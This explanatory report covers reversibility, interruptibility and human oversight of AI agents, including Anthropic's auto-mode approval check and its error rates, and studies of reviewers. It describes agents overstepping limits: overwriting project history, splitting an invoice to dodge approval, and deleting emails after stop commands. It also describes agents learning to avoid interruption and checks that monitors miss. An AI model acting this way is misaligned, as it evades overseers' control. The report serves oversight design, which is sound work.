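If the assistant has overwritten a supplier's details, the firm can restore them from yesterday's copy of the database. But this doesn't recall an email the assistant sent in the meantime or remove the memories it wrote because of the wrong details.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes. Some actions, such as looking up a price, change nothing outside the agent. Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no inverse, but a further action can make the situation acceptable. For example, an agent can send a correction after a wrong email or cancel a ticket for a fee. For irreversible actions, no compensation exists or it costs too much. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends explicit authorisation for any action that nobody can compensate for.

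The idea of compensation comes from databases. In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into smaller ones, T₁ to Tₙ, and giving each a compensating action, C₁ to Cₙ. Each small transaction takes effect as soon as it finishes. If T₃ fails, the system runs C₂ and then C₁. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this approach to AI agents. *POLAR* (2026) describes another example, SagaLLM, which writes the compensating actions when it constructs the workflow.

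Because the small transactions take effect immediately, other people can act on them before any compensation is made. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation may not reverse every external consequence. By the time the firm cancels an order, the supplier may already have turned away another customer.

An agent also has to determine what it has done before it can undo it. Earlier fault tests left out the case in which a service makes a change but its confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with two small open models, running each task with and without the fault. The agents completed 83.5% of the runs without the fault, but they recovered from the lost confirmation in only 46.7% of the tasks they could complete.

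A harness that simply retried failed calls, up to three times, made the change twice in 53.3% of runs. That rate depends as much on the retry rule as on the models. When each request carried a unique key, so that the service could recognise a repeat, recovery on a simulated wire transfer rose from 65% to 100%. But only three of the 12 test tasks used services that supported such keys, and the average gain of 10.7 points across all tasks could be due to chance. The invoice assistant should therefore check with the bank whether a payment went through before it retries or tries to reverse it.

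### Correcting what depended on the error

Suppose the supplier's notice of a new account, which the harness saved as entry 31, turns out to be a forgery, and the assistant has since paid an invoice to that account. With provenance records that cover actions as well as memory entries, a program can follow the links from the forged notice to everything that may need correcting:

| What the program finds | How it depends on the notice | Correction |
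|---|---|---|
| Entry 31 | Copied from the notice | Mark it as false and exclude it from searches |
| A summary of the email thread | Written from the notice and other messages | Rewrite it without the notice |
| A payment of €8,000 | The model received entry 31 | Ask the bank to recall it |
| The note "Invoice paid" | Records the payment | Change it to "paid to a thief, supplier still unpaid" |
| An email telling the supplier that the money is coming | The model received the note | Send a correction |
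| A saved example of a completed payment | Made from the same run | Delete it |

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, call the underlying requirement rollback traceability. Every action must keep a link to the memory entries that justified it, so that a bad entry can be traced to a limited list of actions to repair. Only 27 of the 435 works in their survey of agents with lasting memory include any rollback mechanism.

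The list of dependent items will often be too long, because the model may have received entry 31 along with thirty others and not used it. Rerunning the model with and without the entry can show whether it affected the output. The list can also be too short, because the firm has no record of what the supplier's staff did after they read the assistant's email.

Restoring the entire memory store from last Monday's backup seems simpler, but it would erase every payment note written since then, and the assistant might pay those invoices again. Ding and colleagues warn that after a restore, an agent may also word its requests slightly differently, so outside services treat them as new and carry them out a second time. The harness should therefore keep its record of outside actions separate from the memory it restores.

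### Agents that learn from interruptions

Frequent interruptions could teach an agent to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They looked at reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in. Ignoring the walk outside, a trip earns 0.5 on average, which is less than the robot earns by sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

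An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns. It should come to act in the way that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy:

INT(π) = θI·π_INT + (1 − θI)·π

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the policy that takes over, such as standing still. I is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the situation calls for an interruption. The factor θ starts below 1 and rises towards 1, so that early interruptions don't prevent the agent from exploring.

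The effect of an interruption depends on how the agent learns. Suppose the robot has stepped outside, where its best next action is worth 1, and an operator makes it stand still, which is worth 0. A method called Q-learning updates its estimate for stepping outside with the value of the best next action, so the interruption doesn't lower the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that followed, so the estimate falls. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its updates use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

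These proofs assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, along with bounded rewards, suitable learning rates and endless exploration. They also assume that the designers chose the right rewards. Because every situation must be reachable from every other, the proofs don't cover permanent mistakes, such as paying a thief. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker guarantee for an ideal agent in a much wider class of environments, but no computer could run that agent.

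"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether its approach extends easily to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and are used to train many language models. Scheduled interruptions are another open problem, because an agent should prepare for them instead of acting as if they will never happen. For example, an assistant that will shut down at 2 a.m. shouldn't start a chain of payments a minute earlier.

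The invoice assistant could learn to avoid the bookkeeper by copying its own saved runs, such as one in which it split an €8,000 invoice into two €4,000 payments, neither of which needed approval. Leaving interrupted runs out of memory may not fix this, because Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is also likely to introduce a bias. The assistant would then see only examples of payments nobody had questioned.

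In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky describes keeping agents from learning to avoid interruptions as one part of corrigibility, the broader aim of creating agents that let their makers correct mistakes made in building them. Even an agent that hasn't learned to avoid interruptions may receive a stop command too late. Huang mentions an agent that kept deleting emails after repeated commands to stop.

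### When an override exists only on paper

In *Agentic AI Systems Should Be Evaluated for Structural Governability*, Montes (2026) objects that a system can be nominally interruptible while its decisive commitments happen before anyone can intervene. Suppose the bookkeeper has to approve every payment above €5,000. Compaction has deleted the supplier's new account number, and the router has sent the assistant to an outdated supplier list. The approval screen shows the right supplier, the right amount and the words "account on file", so she approves a payment to the old account.

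The value formula helps separate three ways such an override can fail. Here r is still 1, because no money has moved, but the false negative rate is close to 1, because nothing on the screen reveals the error. The remedy is better information on the screen. If the assistant had already told the supplier that payment was on its way, and the supplier had shipped the goods, r would be lower, and the remedy would be an earlier check. If the assistant had split the invoice into two payments of €4,000, the check would never have run, and the remedy would be a limit on total payments to each supplier.

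Late overrides can still be useful, though the objection is right that an approval button proves little by itself. A bookkeeper who phones the supplier gets information that didn't pass through the agent's memory, and she can refuse the payment whatever the router decided.

But refusing one payment doesn't remove the old number from memory. If the same error returns every month and she catches it 80% of the time, her chance of catching it twelve times in a row is 0.8¹², or about 7%. Montes argues more generally that an intervention has to work faster than accumulated memories bring the old behaviour back.

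Montes offers no measurements and concedes that diagrams and statistics of a system's structure are only proxies. The firm can test its override directly by planting an old account number in a test copy of the system, either in memory, in the supplier list or in the payment call, and running the same invoices with and without the bookkeeper's approval. If she catches the old number in the payment call but misses it when it comes from memory, the approval screen should also show where each account number came from and when someone last confirmed it.

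## Trials of approval checks, automatic and human

The value calculations in the previous section used invented error rates. Anthropic has measured real ones for Claude Code, its programming agent, which runs commands and changes files on a user's computer. By default, the user approves each of these actions. In a newer setting, auto mode, a model does most of the approving. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how often that model blocked harmless actions and let harmful ones through.

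### Which actions reach the check

Most actions never reach the approving model. The harness automatically allows tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, and narrow types of command that the user has permanently allowed. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later with version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. The model checks everything else, including system commands, web requests, calls to outside services, new sub-agents and changes to files outside the project.

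If the invoice firm sorted its assistant's actions this way, the assistant could look up a contract or edit a draft report without approval, but payments and emails would go through the check.

The check consists of a fast filter and a slower review, both run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The filter answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows an action, the harness executes it. If it blocks the action, the model reviews the same material, this time reasoning step by step, and the second answer is final.

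The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action, and the tool results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. Putting both back made the check worse at recognising actions that went beyond the user's request. But without them, the model often can't tell where a value came from. It would see the account number in a payment call, but not the supplier's latest email, so it would probably miss the wrong-account error. The firm would need a separate program to compare account numbers.

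When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness stops the agent and consults the user. If there is no user interface, the harness ends the run.

### What the three test sets measured

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, 52 real actions in which an agent overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send confidential data to outsiders.

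| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overreaching actions let through (52 real) | Data leaks let through (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The review runs only on actions that the filter has flagged, so it can withdraw alarms but not add them. This can lower the false positive rate, but it can also raise the false negative rate. In this test, the review withdrew about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct alarms about overreaching actions. That trade is worth making if false alarms are a serious problem, unless a single missed action can ruin the firm.

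In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

A false negative rate of 17% on 52 overreaching actions means the check missed about nine. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic leaks is much narrower, about 4% to 7%, but it applies only to leaks like the ones Anthropic generated.

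The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore omits overreaching that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a model to detect too. Anthropic also used the set to tune the filter and decide what the model should receive, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases. The company developed the check, ran the test and drew the real actions from its own staff. An outside team with fresh cases could well find a miss rate above 17%, though Anthropic did publish that unflattering figure and calls it "the honest number".

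The 0.4% figure also depends on what the 10,000 actions include. If half of them were file searches and other actions that the harness allows without a check, the false positive rate among the checked actions would be 0.8%.

### How many alarms would be right

Anthropic's test doesn't measure how common harmful actions are. If one checked action in 1,000 were harmful, the check would on average correctly flag 1 × 0.83 = 0.83 actions per 1,000 and wrongly flag 999 × 0.004 = 4.0. A person reviewing every flag would therefore see about five per 1,000 actions, and about 17% of the flags (0.83/4.83) would be right. This figure matches the 17% miss rate by coincidence.

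In general, if b is the share of actions that are harmful, the share of flags that are right is

b(1 − FNR) / [b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR]

Small changes in b make a large difference:

| Harmful actions (assumed) | Flags per 1,000 actions | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12.3 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 2% |

The check is equally accurate in all three rows, but in the last one a reviewer would read about 50 flags to find one harmful action, and might reasonably stop reading them carefully. The fast filter alone would be much worse. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, it would flag about 86 of every 1,000 actions, and about 1% of those flags would be right.

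Auto mode avoids most of this reviewing by sending denials to the agent instead of the user. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry once. If false alarms were independent, it would take about 5,000 harmless checked actions to produce 20 of them. They probably cluster, because an unusual task that triggers one is likely to trigger more.

A check can be valuable even when few of its flags are correct. Under the formula for a check's value, a check with these error rates would be worth about €16.56 per payment, slightly more than one with the invented rates, because a false alarm costs so much less than a wrong payment. But the firm can't simply adopt these rates, since Anthropic measured them on programming work.

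### What a 93% acceptance rate means

Anthropic introduced auto mode partly because of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after many requests for approval. It reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Most of these actions are presumably harmless and deserve approval, so the high rate alone doesn't show that users are inattentive.

A user's acceptance rate doesn't show how many harmful actions they catch. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who refused only harmful actions would accept 99.9%. Real users refuse 7%, perhaps because they often want the agent to do something differently. A user who refused every harmful action and 69 others per 1,000 would accept 93%, but so would a user who refused 7% at random and caught only 7% of the harmful actions.

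There is better evidence that approval fatigue exists. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip reviewing an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Reports of problems can't show how often people approve carelessly, because they leave out careless approvals that caused no harm.

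To measure attention, a researcher has to know which actions are wrong and count how many of them people catch.

### Confident people, undetected defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. A coding agent wrote each program, and the participant had to decide when it was ready to hand in. In two of the tasks, the agent's program contained a silent defect, which violated a requirement but passed the supplied tests. Participants had been told that these tests covered only basic functions.

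Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would reveal little.

Most participants did try to check the program. Dissanayake and colleagues followed each of the 71 cases to see how far the checking got:

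| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Took some step beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 cases, participants reran the example they had been given, asked the agent to "check" its code, or did something similarly general. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Likewise, in the invoice case, a bookkeeper who carefully adds up the invoice has checked the total but not the account number.

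More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers), although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) also found that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

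After three tasks, participants learned how their programs had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks became better targeted but no more frequent. Feedback on missed errors may therefore help reviewers, but every participant received it, so some of the improvement could come from practice.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

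The overall rate of 39% doesn't apply to other work. It ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. The defects were planted and were far more common than in most jobs, with two thirds of the programs containing a silent or visible defect. A bookkeeper who sees one wrong payment in 1,000 has less reason to stay alert and could do worse. The 39% also can't be compared with the 83% of overreaching actions that Anthropic's check caught, because finding a subtle programming error is a different task from recognising an unauthorised command. Anthropic considers auto mode arguably a step backwards for users who carefully approve every action, but it didn't test how many of the 52 actions such users would catch.

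### Explanations, plans and grouped questions

If reviewers miss errors because they look in the wrong place, a better display might help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

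In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes for the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

Magentic-UI lets users edit its plan before it starts, but this guess came up only later. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes more generally that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later action. For the invoice firm, the plan "pay the supplier's invoice" is correct even if the assistant later uses the wrong account number. Plan review can still catch a wrong goal before the agent has done anything.

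The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants rejected 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

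For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the relevant steps and highlighted screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% with the ordinary display to 77% with the new one, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came from accepting two more correct answers.

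The new display did save time when participants correctly rejected an answer, which took them 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 before. One likely reason is that the display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if it hadn't. The sample is small, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result suggests that users' confidence is a poor measure of how well an approval screen works.

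There is less evidence on grouping requests. Two participants in the first study wanted the agent to ask its questions all at once, but the researchers didn't test whether this improved the answers. Grouping could plausibly help with payments, because a bookkeeper who sees the whole day's payments together can notice several to the same new supplier, which she might miss if she approved them one at a time. But a long list may also tempt her to approve everything with one click.

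### Agents that ask for help

An agent that asks a question at the right moment can save a reviewer from having to find the problem. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because they happened to be watching at the time and the other because the agent asked. Even then, the agent failed to find the resident prices for either participant.

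Six participants in that study wanted more clarifying questions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every small choice would be too burdensome, so the difficulty is deciding which choices are worth an interruption.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) also provides weak evidence that asking the user helps. It tested agents on web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for instance into giving up personal information. OpenAI's Operator avoided the manipulation most often and sometimes asked the user to confirm sensitive steps. Operator differs from the other agents in many ways, so this comparison can't show that asking made the difference. A proper trial would run the same agent with and without the ability to ask, and count both the errors avoided and the unnecessary questions.

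An agent also has to recognise when it needs help, but in the repeated-run tests, most agents' stated confidence poorly predicted their success on airline tasks. It therefore seems safer to require the agent to ask before certain actions, such as any payment to a new account, than to let it ask only when it reports low confidence.

### Reminders from a second agent

A second agent, instead of a person, can also supply a missing fact. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a memory agent that follows the working agent's progress and decides when to remind it of something. At each step, the memory agent reads the task and the last eight messages, then updates its notes on requirements, established facts and failed attempts. It then either inserts a short reminder into the working agent's next input or stays silent.

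In one airline task, a customer claimed Gold status, but the records showed an ordinary membership. Without reminders, the working agent paid compensation based on the claim. When reminders were enabled, the memory agent told it to rely on the verified record. Successful reminders often came just before an action that would change a database. The invoice assistant would also need a reminder of the €5,000 limit at that point.

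Claude Opus 4.6 served as the memory agent. These are the shares of tasks completed, with one run per task:

| Tasks | Working agent | Alone | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 command-line tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| 85 command-line tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| 278 customer-service tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| 278 customer-service tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

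Sonnet gained more than Opus, which solved only two more of the command-line tasks. Wu and colleagues take Opus's gains as evidence that reminders do more than make up for a weak model. They may be right, but a gain of two tasks in a single run could be chance. Some of Sonnet's gain probably comes from having a stronger model review its work.

The comparisons with simpler versions point the same way. Wu and colleagues tested these on the customer-service tasks with Sonnet, running the full system again:

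| What Sonnet received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No help | 55.0% |
| All of the memory agent's notes at every step | 58.6% |
| Advice from Opus without any stored notes | 60.8% |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5% |
| Reminders only when the memory agent chose | 61.2% |

Advice without stored notes achieved most of the gain, although it lowered success on the airline tasks from 68% to 62%. Choosing when to remind was no better than reminding at every step, with a difference of one task out of 278. Selective reminders score higher (64.3% against 63.5%) on the average that Wu and colleagues emphasise, which gives the shop, airline and telecom domains equal weight, but this difference is too small to show that staying silent at some steps improves results. Showing all the notes was less effective, which suggests that a short, relevant reminder works better than a long list.

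The memory agent sometimes presented a guess too confidently, repeated what the working agent already knew, or raised a concern that led to unnecessary checks. Wu and colleagues also tried a smaller memory agent, Qwen3.5-27B, with the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B as the working agent. Without training, this memory agent slightly lowered the working agent's scores on a separate set of command-line tasks. After training, it raised the working agent's success rate on the 85 command-line tasks from 37.6% to 41.1%.

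Task success doesn't measure how many reminders were unnecessary. *ReplayRCA* (2026) has a stricter test for a model that supervises an agent. The supervisor may intervene only once per run, before an irreversible action, and both missed mistakes and unnecessary interventions count against it. The invoice firm could score reminders the same way. It should also keep the approval check, because the assistant can ignore a reminder.

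### What regulators ask of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
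- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, but when a system identifies someone from biometric data, two qualified people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The article will apply from the same dates as the Act's logging rules, and the invoice assistant probably falls outside both.

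The experiments suggest that a system could meet these design requirements and still have ineffective oversight. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* knew the tests were incomplete and could inspect, reject or rewrite the program, but they still left 61% of the silent defects unfixed.

On 19 October 2026, the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The publication draws on the FCA's supervision and its testing work with firms. It contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to a law firm's summary, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

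The FCA's examples of good practice include clearly defined human oversight, trained staff to carry it out, and set triggers for passing a problem to someone more senior. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that oversight should be meaningful and not a box-ticking exercise. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision. One firm did better by having an independent ethics panel review proposed uses before deployment, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. The FCA also wants firms to keep checking agents after deployment and to include serious AI failures and near misses in their incident reporting.

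As these summaries describe them, neither the Act nor the FCA's examples set a minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that firms measure this share by planting known errors among the actions reviewers have to approve and counting how many they catch. It also proposes limiting each reviewer's workload. If requests exceeded the limit, the firm would slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

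The bookkeeper could receive planted invoices with old account numbers, linked to a test version of the payment tool so that no money moves if she approves one. If she caught 8 of 10, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 49% to 94%. If she caught 40 of 50, the range would narrow to 67% to 89%. The planted invoices should be rare enough that she doesn't expect one in every batch, so testing her on 50 may take months.

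The firm could also use planted errors to compare approval screens. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* has a useful design. It divides 80 volunteers equally among four screens and gives each person 12 decisions. Two of the screens contain the same facts, but one lists past events by time and the other arranges them by their combined consequences. Any reliable difference between those two groups would come from the arrangement. To compare approving each action with setting rules in advance, the firm could follow *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Everyone in that experiment supervises the same 18 actions over a simulated day, and the groups differ only in which actions trigger a prompt, run automatically or are blocked.

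## Observation and surveys of agents in use

In a trial, researchers set the tasks and know the answers. To learn how people supervise agents in their own work, they need usage records and surveys. Anthropic has some of the largest collections of these records because it can see how people use Claude Code.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some come from Claude Code, where the company can follow a whole session. The rest come from its public API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Anthropic's models. To protect users' privacy, Claude classifies the interactions so that researchers don't read them. The study excludes groups of similar actions that involve too few customers, so rare uses don't appear in the results.

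For Claude Code, the main unit is the turn, which starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns for users with around ten sessions to about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in oversight strategy, in which newcomers approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

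### Do experienced users supervise differently?

That reading is plausible, but the same curves could have other causes, such as selection. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. To reach 750 sessions in that time, someone had to average about five a day. Such people may have been unusual from the start.

The average could rise even if nobody changed their habits. Suppose one new user in six is an enthusiast who approves everything automatically in 45% of sessions, and the others do so in 15%, which gives an average of 20%. If enthusiasts make up nine tenths of those who reach 750 sessions, the average there is 42%. The rise would be gradual because lighter users would drop out gradually, so the smooth curve isn't good evidence that trust builds up over time. Following the same people from their first session to their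 750th would show whether their habits change.

The tasks also changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. Users who gained experience in those months were probably also taking on different work, and Anthropic concedes that harder tasks would need more human input.

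Longer turns could have a similar effect, because they leave more time for an interruption. If experienced users' turns lasted twice as long as newcomers', their 9% interruption rate per turn would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute than the newcomers' 5%. The study doesn't report turn length by experience. In the later data, however, a prompt from someone with expert knowledge of the task set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice.

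The product's design also affects the figures. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so new users start with the most cautious setting whatever their preference. Anthropic has since introduced auto mode, which uses a model-based check, so a later rise in automatic approval could mean that users had switched to that mode rather than dropped checks altogether.

Even if the change of strategy is real, the interruption rate is a poor measure of how many errors users catch. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns (0.09 × 0.32). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely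 exist anywhere else* describes the rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9% as slight and notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

A survey gives some reason to doubt that developers who delegate more to agents compensate with closer review or more safeguards. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities and how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Greater autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action, and it was not associated with greater use of safeguards in any activity. However, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which is the kind of supervision Anthropic has in mind, though the survey can't show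 how well they watched.

### Agents that stop and users who stop them

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. According to the study's summary, which Kostov reposted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, Claude Code stops to ask more than twice as often as users interrupt it on the most complex tasks. The body of the study uses "more than twice as often" to compare the most complex tasks with the simplest, so the two statements could both be true.

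Independent data suggest the opposite. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool and published their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%.

The two studies cover different people and months, and they may not count the same events. Anthropic's reasons for Claude stopping include presenting a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%) and asking for approval (11%). A stricter definition of a clarifying question might leave some of these out. The claim that agents stop themselves more often than users stop them holds only for Anthropic's count until someone applies one definition to both datasets. Neither count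 measures whether the agent asked at the right moment.

Interruptions are also a small part of what users do. In SWE-chat, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, usually once the agent had finished its turn. Including interruptions raises this to about 50%. A model labelled these reactions, so both figures are approximate. Programmers can often wait until the end of a turn without much harm, because the code is still on their own computer. The invoice firm can't supervise payments that way, because the money has left by the end of the turn.

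Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from the company's customers. In 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, people were active for at most 30% of the time, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. Some of this difference comes from measuring activity as a share of the turn's length, rather than from a loss of oversight. Someone who spends ten minutes checking a 90-minute turn is active for only 11% of it. One agent in the sample ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests. The records also don't show whether a user was interrupting the agent or adding information.

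Who makes which decisions may matter more to oversight than how often people interrupt the agent. In Anthropic's sample of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out. The wrong payment in the invoice case was a failure in carrying out the task, since the bookkeeper wanted the supplier paid and the assistant chose the account.

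### Why single API calls don't show a trajectory

Anthropic's API data cover thousands of customers, but the company can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session. It therefore analysed 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls individually.

Suppose the invoice assistant sends one request to look up the supplier, another to make the payment and a third to save a note. A researcher who samples the payment request can see the system prompt and the conversation up to that point. If compaction has removed the €5,000 rule, the researcher sees only a summary that omits it. The note, the work of any sub-agent and last week's session are in other requests, and nothing reliably connects them. If the assistant splits an €8,000 invoice into two payments of €4,000, a sampled request can look proper.

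SyFI is a University of Washington collection of 357,161 agent steps. Its software reconstructs how long an agent took to answer a request by following the steps in order from the user's message to the next one. Even this requires a session identifier on each step and the time of the message that started the request. Anthropic has no session identifier for its customers' agents.

Percentages of calls are hard to translate into percentages of runs. Anthropic classed 0.8% of calls as irreversible. If every run had 50 calls, 40% of runs could have contained one irreversible call each, or 0.8% of runs could have contained only irreversible calls. The sample also overrepresents agents that make many calls. If a coding agent makes 200 calls per task and an invoice assistant makes four, and both do the same number of tasks, 98% of the sampled calls will come from the coding agent. This may help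 explain why software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls.

A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Anthropic calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. But it also acknowledges that a customer may have staff who review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it, so the estimates could also be too low.

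### What practitioners report

People who build agents know about reviews that a model provider can't see. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They recruited survey respondents through a Berkeley conference and online course, an industry meetup and professional networks. Their main results cover the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or being piloted.

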